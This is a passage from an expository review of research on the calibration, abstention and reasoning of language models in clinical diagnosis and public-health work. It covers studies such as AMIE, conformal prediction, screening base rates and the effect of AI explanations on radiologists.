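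Agreement between a model's repeated answers can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) tested for such mistakes with 100 questions written to trigger a familiar but wrong response. In one, a drowsy patient takes blood thinners, which usually calls for a brain scan to look for bleeding. But the patient also has anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never formed, so the intended answer is to gather more information. Each model answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days.

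On 20 of the questions, most of the five physicians who took the test were wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 11 of these correctly in clearly more than half of its runs, and five incorrectly in clearly more than half. A hospital that trusted agreement between runs would have accepted a wrong answer on those five, because the model kept repeating it.

Semantic entropy refines the idea of agreement by comparing meanings instead of words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar set out the approach in *Semantic uncertainty* (2023). The model answers several times, a program groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

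Semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

Suppose a model answers a question ten times in ten different wordings, of which seven mean a heart attack and three mean reflux. The entropy is 3.32 (using logarithms to base 2), the maximum for ten answers, if each wording counts as a different answer, but only 0.88 if answers with the same meaning are grouped together. If all ten answers meant reflux, this semantic entropy would be zero even if the patient were having a heart attack. Low semantic entropy shows that the model is consistent, so, like simple agreement, it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. It also depends on whatever does the grouping, usually another language model, which has to classify "indigestion" and "reflux" as one answer or two.

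### Confidence in a real clinic

Most of these measurements come from written questions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's confidence during conversations between real patients and AMIE, a chatbot that Google built to take a medical history and suggest possible diagnoses. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, but after 50 conversations the researchers moved it to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow.

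Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it looked likely to cause harm. No physician had to stop a conversation, but the supervising physician made a remark to the patient on three occasions, once to correct AMIE for treating a past operation as an upcoming one.

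Two patients never had their appointment, which left 98. Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output worked out each final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases and at the top in 55. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, so AMIE was partly compared with a clinician's best judgement.

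Other physicians rated the diagnoses and plans without being told who had written them. They found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The staff's plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The staff could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's conversation, which gave them a considerable advantage. In surveys from 44 visits where the clinician had read AMIE's summary, 75% of the responses rated it as helpful. But every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved anyone's care.

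Between replies, AMIE kept a working list of diagnoses with a probability for each, in reasoning that neither patients nor clinicians saw. The researchers compared the 55 conversations in which its top diagnosis was right with the 43 in which it was wrong. In both groups, the probability of the top diagnosis rose during the conversation and the entropy of the list fell as AMIE narrowed it down, but neither measure of confidence was associated with accuracy.

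In the successful conversations, however, AMIE's list of diagnoses was already much more accurate after the first exchange than in the unsuccessful ones, and it improved with further questions. In the unsuccessful conversations, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, so a clinician who saw it rise during one of the 43 unsuccessful conversations might reasonably have thought that the extra questions were helping.

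This is the most realistic evidence available, but the analysis was small and exploratory, and it could have missed a modest difference between the groups. The label "unsuccessful" is also harsh, because in 33 of the 43 conversations AMIE listed the right diagnosis but did not rank it first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, judged the lists turn by turn, and Google's parent company funded the study. The entropy was calculated from the probabilities AMIE stated within each conversation, not from repeated answers, so the result is not evidence against semantic entropy. Brodeur and colleagues add that physicians' confidence was an equally poor guide to accuracy in earlier studies.

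### How far a new finding should shift a judgement

AMIE's rising confidence may reflect a more general difficulty with weighing new information. Script concordance tests measure this directly by comparing a model's shifts in belief with those of an expert panel. The tests are meant for ambiguous situations (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). Usually, the panel's most popular answer earns a full mark and the others earn partial marks in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2, then −1 earns one mark, 0 earns half a mark and −2 earns a sixth.

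McCoy and colleagues' 750 items, on which models favoured the extremes of the scale, also allow a comparison between reasoning models and an ordinary one. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives these scores:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 58.2% |
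| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Reasoning | 52.1% |

GPT-4o beat three of the four reasoning models. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* calls GPT-4o's lead over o1-preview surprising because o1-preview usually does better on medical tests. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

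These scores fit the suspicion that reasoning training makes models commit too soon, but they don't settle it. If such training were the main cause, o3 should not have come first. The models also differ in many other ways, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier. In addition, a model can lose marks for using the scale differently from the panel, for example by treating "+2" as "this clearly helps" when the panel reserves it for near-proof. Jiang and colleagues regard the test as supporting evidence about how models revise their beliefs, and warn against treating it as a score for how models express uncertainty in ordinary text.

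### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

Reasoning models tend to state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found this on general questions, although the models still rarely stated confidence below 55%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* also found a closer link between stated confidence and correctness in reasoning models.

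Medical studies give weaker support for the same conclusion. Shidara and colleagues found that newer reasoning models tended to be better calibrated, as measured by agreement among repeated answers. An earlier study of the same kind, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were both overconfident. But *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026), which used brain images, found the best calibration in Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model without built-in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate but less well calibrated.

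Calibration results are much less favourable when the same model reasons for longer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning improved calibration when it also made the answers more accurate. When accuracy barely changed, the ECE grew because the model put more of its answers in the highest confidence range without getting more of them right. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became more overconfident, while Claude's overconfidence stayed about the same.

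*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in scientific statements, including some from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency. On the IARC statements, the model overstated the experts' confidence by 15.6 percentage points with no reasoning and by 35.6 points with 320 tokens of reasoning. An official who used it to summarise the evidence on a suspected carcinogen would have got a less accurate picture of the uncertainty with reasoning than without it.

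The effect seems weaker in some later models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test published in July, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.078 at low effort, 0.067 at the standard setting and 0.076 at high effort. Its accuracy also stayed between 74.9% and 76.6%. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that confidence grows faster than accuracy beyond a certain point, but its evidence comes mainly from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model.

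One clear result points in the other direction. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several correct solutions and found that longer reflection made models' answers more complete and the models less overconfident. Listing the possible causes of chest pain is a task of this kind, so the same might hold for a first list of diagnoses.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that asking small models to reason step by step about medical images improved their calibration little or not at all. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a May 2026 study of epilepsy, found that showing models a specialist's worked reasoning raised their average confidence, measured from the spread of their probabilities, by 21%. It also found that high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer.

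Longer reasoning improves calibration mainly where it improves the answers. Otherwise it tends to leave confidence unchanged or raise it. One plausible reason is that the reasoning becomes part of the input the model uses to generate its confidence estimate, so ten sentences in favour of reflux can raise that estimate more than two would, even if they add no new evidence. A long chain of reasoning may indicate that the question was hard, but its length is not a reason to trust the model's stated confidence.

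### Declining to answer

The obvious use for a confidence figure is to set a threshold and have the model refer any case below it to a person. Raising the threshold should reduce errors but leave more cases for people to handle. Whether the reduction in errors justifies the extra work depends on how well the confidence figures separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

If the model with the ECE of 0.125 answers everything, it gets 75 of its 200 answers wrong, or 37.5%. With a threshold of 80%, it answers only the 100 cases in the confident group and still gets 30% of those wrong. The clinic has to handle the other 100 cases, 55 of which the model would have got right, for a fairly small reduction in the error rate. A model that perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would have passed on only the 75 cases it would get wrong.

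Bad calibration also makes it hard to choose the threshold. Under the earlier scoring rule, a wrong answer loses three points and the threshold for answering is 75%. The confident group passes with a confidence of 90%, but only 70% of its answers are right, so the clinic would do better to have the model answer none of them.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that even highly accurate models often answered medical multiple-choice questions when they were uncertain. Using larger models or more elaborate prompts made little difference. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped far more than changing the question. That option is easy to add to a form with fixed choices, but a patient typing into a chatbot does not supply a list of options.

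Reasoning training seems to make models less likely to abstain when information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two reasoning models, s1 and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, with their counterparts that had no such training. The reasoning models showed a 24% drop in abstention on average. They often made up the missing context, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning, so a reader who saw only the answer would have missed the doubt.

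*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they still tended to be worse at abstaining than ordinary versions of the same models, even when the prompt warned that information might be missing. Their chains of reasoning often identified the missing information early but then continued at length. Rewarding the models for efficient reasoning improved abstention, which suggests that the problem comes from how developers train them and is not inherent in step-by-step reasoning.

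Both of these are general tests, and the best medical evidence is more encouraging. Shidara and colleagues tested models on questions, 53% of which offered the option of seeking more data. The strongest reasoning models avoided the familiar wrong answer more often than weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75% and the five physicians averaged 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sets of findings are compatible if models benefit from having "obtain more information" listed as an option. A model may choose that option when it is listed but not ask for more information when a patient leaves out something important.

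### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to doubt. Instead of giving one answer or none, the model returns a set of possible answers, and a separate calculation makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) states the guarantee as

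P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the user will accept. For α = 0.10, the set should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

The calculation needs past cases with known diagnoses. Suppose a clinic has 99 such cases. It scores each one by subtracting the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis from 1, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90, the 90th. If that score is 0.93, the set for a new patient will include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.07. If the model gives a patient reflux 62%, a heart attack 25%, muscle strain 9% and gallstones 4%, the set contains the first three, so a heart attack stays on the list even though reflux is rated much more likely.

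The method does not require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model produces large sets. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (November 2026) tested the method on two open models, Qwen and Jais. The share of sets containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at the 90% target, the sets were large. Qwen's sets contained an average of 63% of the options for English questions and 78% for Arabic ones, while Jais's contained 86% and 89%. Randomly chosen sets would need 90% of the options to reach the same target. Jais's sets contained every option, and so ruled out no answers, for 55% of the English questions and 67% of the Arabic ones.

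The 90% guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. When Qwen returned a single answer, its most certain-looking output, that answer was right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. The sets that listed every option always included the right one, which raised the average to 90%. A clinic that acted on the single answers and sent the larger sets to a doctor would therefore be acting on answers that fall short of the guarantee.

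Finally, the guarantee assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they could have been drawn from the same pool in any order. A threshold set using hospital patients may not work for people who consult a chatbot at home, and one set in summer may fail when influenza arrives. During an outbreak of a new disease, the past cases would contain no example of it, and the sets would look the same as before.

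## What goes wrong when models reason about whole populations?

A language model that advises a health agency has to use delayed data to reason about thousands of people whom nobody has examined. In an epidemic, infections are followed by reported cases, then hospital admissions, then deaths, so a rise in deaths reflects infections from weeks earlier. The agency's own actions also change the figures. If it closes schools and cases fall, the closure may have worked or the wave may already have been ending, and the agency can't observe what would have happened if schools had stayed open.

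Closing schools may protect grandparents but harm their grandchildren's education. A patient can decide which risks to accept, but a public-health agency has to weigh one group's losses against another's. Its mistakes also affect more people, because an error in its screening advice reaches everyone who is screened.

### A positive test for a rare disease

Suppose an agency offers a screening test for a disease to 100,000 people, 0.2% of whom have it. The test gives a positive result for 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and a negative result for 95% of those who don't (its specificity).

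| | Have the disease | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 180 | 4,990 | 5,170 |
| Negative result | 20 | 94,810 | 94,830 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 5,170 people with a positive result have the disease, or about 3.5%. This share is the positive predictive value, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the test:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

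= (0.90 × 0.002) / (0.90 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 0.035

A fluent chain of reasoning can easily go wrong here. A model might write that the test detects 90% of cases, that this person tested positive, and that the chance of disease is therefore 90%. The first two statements are true, but the conclusion confuses the share of ill people who test positive with the share of people with positive results who are ill. An agency that accepted this conclusion would expect about 4,650 real cases among the positive results, so it might book far too many specialist appointments and frighten thousands of healthy people.

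The same reasoning would do much less damage in a hospital clinic. If 20% of the patients there had the disease, a positive result would be right 82% of the time, so an answer of 90% would not be far off. A model could make this mistake in a clinic for a long time without anyone noticing, then give badly wrong answers when an agency used it for screening.

Physicians make this mistake too. In one study, 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed to solve a breast cancer problem of this kind, according to *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports that with a 1% base rate, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a woman who tests positive in breast cancer screening has about a 7% chance of having the disease, but that physicians often give the sensitivity instead. Such errors can lead to distress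 and unnecessary medical care for the people tested, according to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*.

### How models handle base rates

Models mostly avoid this error on textbook problems, even though they learn from text that people wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 100 times on each of five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. The table shows the median estimates of the chance of disease after a positive result.

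| Case | Correct answer | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook statistics problem | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Bacteria in the urine without symptoms | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

GPT-4 solved the textbook problem that most of the clinicians got wrong, but it was as wrong as they were on the heart case. Its estimate before the heart test was 3%, within the correct range of 1% to 4%, so it had not ignored the base rate. It then treated a positive result as multiplying the odds of disease by about 70, when the correct figures imply a factor of two or three. In the urine case, the question described the patient as having an infection, and GPT-4 probably accepted that label. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview did much better on the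 heart case.

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, also found that GPT-4 handled base rates well. When they had it answer as 500 imaginary clinicians, it corrected for false positives on a viral screening test 94% of the time in one version of the case and 93% in the other. But it showed strong biases in the other nine tests. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 recommended a lung cancer operation in 75% of answers when the case gave the survival rate and in 12% when the case gave the equivalent death rate. An agency can describe a vaccine's effects either way, so a model that gets the arithmetic right could still give different advice depending on the wording.

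Newer models do very well when the problem contains all the information needed to solve it. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on invented datasets in which each past case had up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome. The model had to estimate the probability of the outcome in a new case and, separately, choose an action given the penalty for each kind of mistake. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on cases with one feature or none. Errors appeared with three features and grew with five.

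Sun and colleagues divide the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

Total loss = loss from a wrong probability + loss from acting against the stated probability

In the screening example, suppose the agency considers a missed case 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and after a single positive result it is only 3.5%. A model might still recommend a biopsy because it wrongly calculates a 90% chance of disease, or because it correctly calculates 3.5% but misapplies the costs. Either way, the expected cost of following the recommendation is 0.97 for each person with a positive result, compared with 0.66 for no biopsy.

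The best models' remaining errors came mainly from wrong probabilities. GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off also misapplied the costs, even on the simplest problems. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, it chose the right action only 87% to 90% of the time, whereas with reasoning on it did so reliably. This comparison of one model with itself is unusually clear evidence that trained reasoning helps, though only with calculations on invented data. Some of the wrong probabilities may have been reasonable guesses, since the models had to infer how the features affected the outcome, and their errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored them against a different rule.

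A model can reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. Teachers often recommend replacing percentages with counts of people, as in the screening table. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini had to use this method on a puzzle about a hidden card. Gemini's response proposed imagining 100 scenarios, but then went back to percentages and reached the right conclusion by a wrong argument. ChatGPT calculated the answer correctly in two ways.

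For an agency, wrong inputs are now probably a bigger risk than a wrong formula. If an outbreak raised the base rate in the screening example from 0.2% to 2%, a positive result would be right 27% of the time instead of 3.5%. A model that used the old base rate would get the wrong answer even if it calculated perfectly. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* argues that an agency can't read the base rate from the model's token probabilities. Models learn from text, and medical journals, for instance, cover rare diseases far more often than doctors see them.

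### Drawing conclusions from epidemiological studies

Agencies also have to work out what published research implies. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EpiQAL*, tested this with 1,432 multiple-choice questions based on articles from a journal of tropical diseases. Some questions ask for a fact stated in the article, and others require the model to combine several findings. For the rest, the researchers removed the article's discussion section and asked which conclusion the remaining text supported. Fifteen models answered every question with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Averaging their scores gives these shares of exactly correct answers:

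| Type of question | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | 79% | 81% |
| Combining findings | 55% | 64% |
| Missing conclusion | 52% | 54% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most on questions that required the model to combine findings. Eleven of the 15 models improved on these questions, and Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 32% to 67%. It made little difference on questions about stated facts, where the model only has to find the answer in the text. Results were mixed on missing conclusions, where GPT-5-mini's score fell from 60% to 56%.

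Wei and colleagues say models struggle most with multi-step inference, which requires combining findings. Their figures don't clearly support this, because the average score was slightly lower on missing conclusions than on inference. Without written steps, four models scored above 70% on inference, but only two did on missing conclusions.

Some of the low scores may also come from models ticking too many options. Each of these harder questions had one right answer, but the prompt said there might be several or none, and a model that ticked the right option and one other got no credit. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the inference questions were exactly right only 22% of the time, but it scored 65% on a measure that rewards partly right answers. Mistral-7B, a small model that rarely ticked extra options, beat every larger model on the missing-conclusion questions.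 Extra answers could lead a public-health agency to spend money fighting something that played no part in an outbreak.

On questions about missing conclusions, models wrongly picked speculative options 21% of the time and options that reversed cause and effect 13% of the time. No epidemiologists took the test, so nobody knows how many would have made the same choices. The questions were also written by a language model. Two of the tested models did about as well on inference without the article as with it, which suggests they relied on what they had already learned.

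*From Knowledge to Inference* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) aims to cover more of public health with newer models, but it is less convincing. It used language models to write the questions and score the answers. GPT-5-mini scored 3.6 out of 10, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 5.9. GPT-5-mini had beaten Qwen3-8B on all three parts of EpiQAL, so the scores may partly reflect bias in the scoring model.

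### Outbreak investigation and official guidance

Researchers gave three reasoning models and three ordinary ones the 2025 entrance exam for a training programme in field epidemiology, the on-site investigation of outbreaks, in China's Zhejiang province. They compared the models' results with those of 35 junior epidemiologists. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Potential in Field Epidemiology Investigation*, published in *China CDC Weekly* in October 2025, reports no advantage for the reasoning models.

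DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had the best score on the 20 multiple-choice questions, at 75%. The reasoning models Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 65% and 40%, and GPT-4o also scored 40%. The epidemiologists' median score was 60%. With so few questions, the margin of error around DeepSeek-V3's score spans 51% to 91%, so the ranking could easily change on another exam. The exam was also in Chinese, which may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

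The exam continued with a four-question outbreak case, and the models saw each question only after answering the one before. Five of the six models beat at least three-quarters of the epidemiologists on data analysis, but only DeepSeek-V3 did so on the official control measures for a particular disease. The reasoning models mixed facts from different years in their chains of reasoning and could not tell which were out of date. More reasoning is unlikely to fix this, because a model can reason correctly from a rule that the agency has since replaced and still get the wrong answer.

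The UK Health Security Agency tested models' knowledge of official guidance on a much larger scale. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) drew 8,090 multiple-choice questions from 687 government documents. They also asked the models 760 of the questions without the answer options, as a chatbot user would.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 92% | 74% |
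| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 41% |

People without public-health training scored 88% on multiple-choice questions when they could use a search engine for about two minutes per question. The best models scored higher, but none of the 24 models exceeded 75% when they had to answer without options. The options had helped them recognise the right advice or rule out the wrong advice. Their free answers also often included recommendations that were not in the guidance. Some of these may be medically sound, but they could still cause confusion if a chatbot tells people to isolate for longer than the agency does.

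The two reasoning models did no better than the others on multiple choice, but their scores fell the least when they had to answer without options. Harris and colleagues suggest that these models may recall a wide range of information while reasoning and then include only the official advice in the answer. The models also did better on guidance for the public than on guidance for clinicians. On free answers, o1 scored 86% for public guidance and 71% for clinical guidance. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none could look anything up, though many current products can. GPT-4o-mini marked the free answers against the source documents, so the exact scores depend partly on how it marked them.

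### Forecasting notifiable diseases

Forecasting is a different test, because a language model can predict case numbers without writing any reasoning. In *Large language models as versatile predictive engines for notifiable infectious diseases*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on monthly reports from China and the United States. Given a short sentence naming the month, disease and outcome, the model predicted a single number. The researchers compared it with six standard forecasting methods on 111 tasks covering 79 diseases.

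The retrained model had a better average rank than every other method, but only its lead over XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was larger than chance would easily explain. For infections that spread through blood, such as hepatitis B, its typical error was nearly twice that of the best standard method. Without retraining, the same model's predictions were typically off by more than a million cases or deaths a month.

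An agency could reasonably add such a model to its existing methods, but the results aren't evidence that step-by-step reasoning improves forecasts. The model also gives officials no chain of reasoning to read when a forecast looks wrong.

### Testing policies on simulated epidemics

A forecast estimates what will happen, but an agency also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. EpiWorld, a research system, pairs a language model with a simulator that predicts how an epidemic would respond to a policy. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, first turn official protocols into a series of checks:

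Allowed measures = all measures that pass every protocol check in the current situation

Standard tools then estimate how fast the disease is spreading and how severe it is. The language model uses these estimates to propose measures and writes out its reasons. The simulator, a neural network trained on epidemic data, predicts infections, admissions and deaths in each region week by week. After several simulated epidemics, another part of the system records lessons, for example about acting too late. The system can use these lessons to adjust the estimates but not to loosen the protocols.

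On data from the Omicron wave in the United States, the proposed policies reduced simulated hospital admissions over eight weeks by 59% compared with the states' actual policies. The language model without the recorded lessons or the standard tools achieved a 46% reduction, and the best of three older methods achieved 37.5%.

The protocols constrained the model less than the design suggests. In 42% of 2,640 decisions they allowed nothing stronger than hand hygiene, and they never allowed a full stay-at-home order. Yet 41% of the model's proposals fell outside the limits. In nearly all of these, the model proposed keeping masks and testing in place while a wave was declining. Memon and colleagues consider this almost no burden, but people who have to wear the masks might disagree, and protocols exist partly to settle such trade-offs in advance. Memon and colleagues judged the remaining 2%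 of proposals unsafe, and the system passed them to a person for approval.

The 59% comes from a simulator, and nobody can replay the Omicron wave to check it. Memon and colleagues repeated another experiment in a second simulator, and the methods ranked in the same order. But the second simulator had generated the data for that experiment, so the agreement can't show that either simulator matches a real epidemic. Both could mispredict how long people would obey the rules, or the effects of combinations of measures that no state has tried. The score also counted only hospital admissions, so it didn't penalize policies for keeping children out of school.

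Lessons from one epidemic may not suit the next, even in simulation. When Memon and colleagues applied lessons from Omicron to the first wave of a new disease, they made outcomes 12% worse. The simulator was also overconfident, since ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained only about 68%.

None of these studies traced a model's reasoning through to a real agency's policy and that policy's effect on the population. To learn how the model's advice affected the results, an agency would have to record the advice before deciding, note whether officials followed it, and compare the results with those of similar places that decided without a model.

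### Invented sources in official documents

In the Zhejiang exam, several models supported their answers on the outbreak case with guidelines or technical documents that did not exist. The researchers collected the answers directly from the models, so the models must have invented these sources. AI's role is harder to establish when invented sources appear in a published document.

The best-known case is the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, from May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that it cited seven studies that did not appear to exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. The White House blamed formatting issues, and officials corrected the references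 without saying whether anyone had used AI. The marker is strong evidence that somebody used an OpenAI product to collect references, but it does not show that a model wrote the report's arguments or chose its recommendations.

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a health workforce plan for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada. In November 2025, a local news site, The Independent, reported that the plan cited papers that did not exist. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations but not to write the plan, and it stood by its recommendations.

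The US report seems to have contained two different faults, invented sources and bad inferences. It cited a real review as evidence about psychotherapy, but one of the review's authors told NOTUS that the review had covered only antidepressants. People also misread studies without AI, so this mistake is weak evidence that a model was involved.

Searching for a source's title can show that it was invented, but it does not reveal a bad inference. The chain of reasoning that mistook a sensitivity of 90% for a 90% chance of disease could correctly cite a real study for the sensitivity. An invented reference can also accompany a true claim. Officials who replace it with a real one still have to check that the new source supports what the report says.

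## How does reading the reasoning change what people decide?

Reading a model's reasoning may help someone notice a false step and reject the answer, but it may also persuade them to accept an answer they would otherwise have questioned. Researchers have found both effects, mostly by giving clinicians written cases and varying the accompanying AI advice.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Aviation researchers described it first, and it affects experienced doctors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion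 was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

An explanation might reduce this bias by giving the reader something to check. Studies of AI that reads images have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that dermatologists were more accurate when the AI's predictions came with explanations. But in a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians, led by Sarah Jabbour, biased AI predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to restore it. Bihorac (2026) describes that study in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*.

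### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of written reasoning. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case included a few sentences about the patient and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list.

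The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group had no AI help. The other three saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. The first of these saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second saw five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and the third saw one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

The group given step-by-step explanations was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group given only the diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than the group given the list. The margin of error for the advantage over the diagnosis alone runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be very small. Neither the diagnosis alone nor the list was clearly better than no AI.

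Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the model and when to overrule it. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

| Model's advice | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, sound explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
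| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the model was wrong, radiologists followed a step-by-step explanation 30.4% of the time, about as often as they followed a bare diagnosis and less often than they followed the list. These rates are uncertain because only four of the 20 step-by-step explanations ended in a wrong diagnosis.

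Showing the reasoning had its clearest advantage over showing the diagnosis alone when the model was right but its explanation was faulty. In this group, 94.0% of the answers agreed with the model, even though a radiologist who checked each step and found a fault should have become more doubtful. The detailed text may have persuaded readers without their checking it closely, which helped here only because the diagnosis was right.

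One case involved a 59-year-old woman with a painful mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and masses in her liver. The step-by-step explanation correctly named a melanoma of the eye that had spread. It cited the surgical removal of the eye as "pathological confirmation", although the case gave no laboratory result. The list of five diagnoses put another kind of cancer first and didn't include melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options can make a list look complete, so readers stop considering others.

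In this example, the model wrote its reasons after its diagnosis. The experiment measures how readers respond to such an explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

The groups also received advice of different quality. The step-by-step prompt produced the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the bare diagnosis and 13 for the first place on the list. One extra correct case can raise the accuracy of readers who follow good advice by up to five percentage points. The step-by-step group was still more accurate when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the advice. But when they kept only cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in all three formats, the format made no significant difference. Readers' accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this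 comparison leaves out the cases where the advice mattered most.

### Physicians who received planted errors

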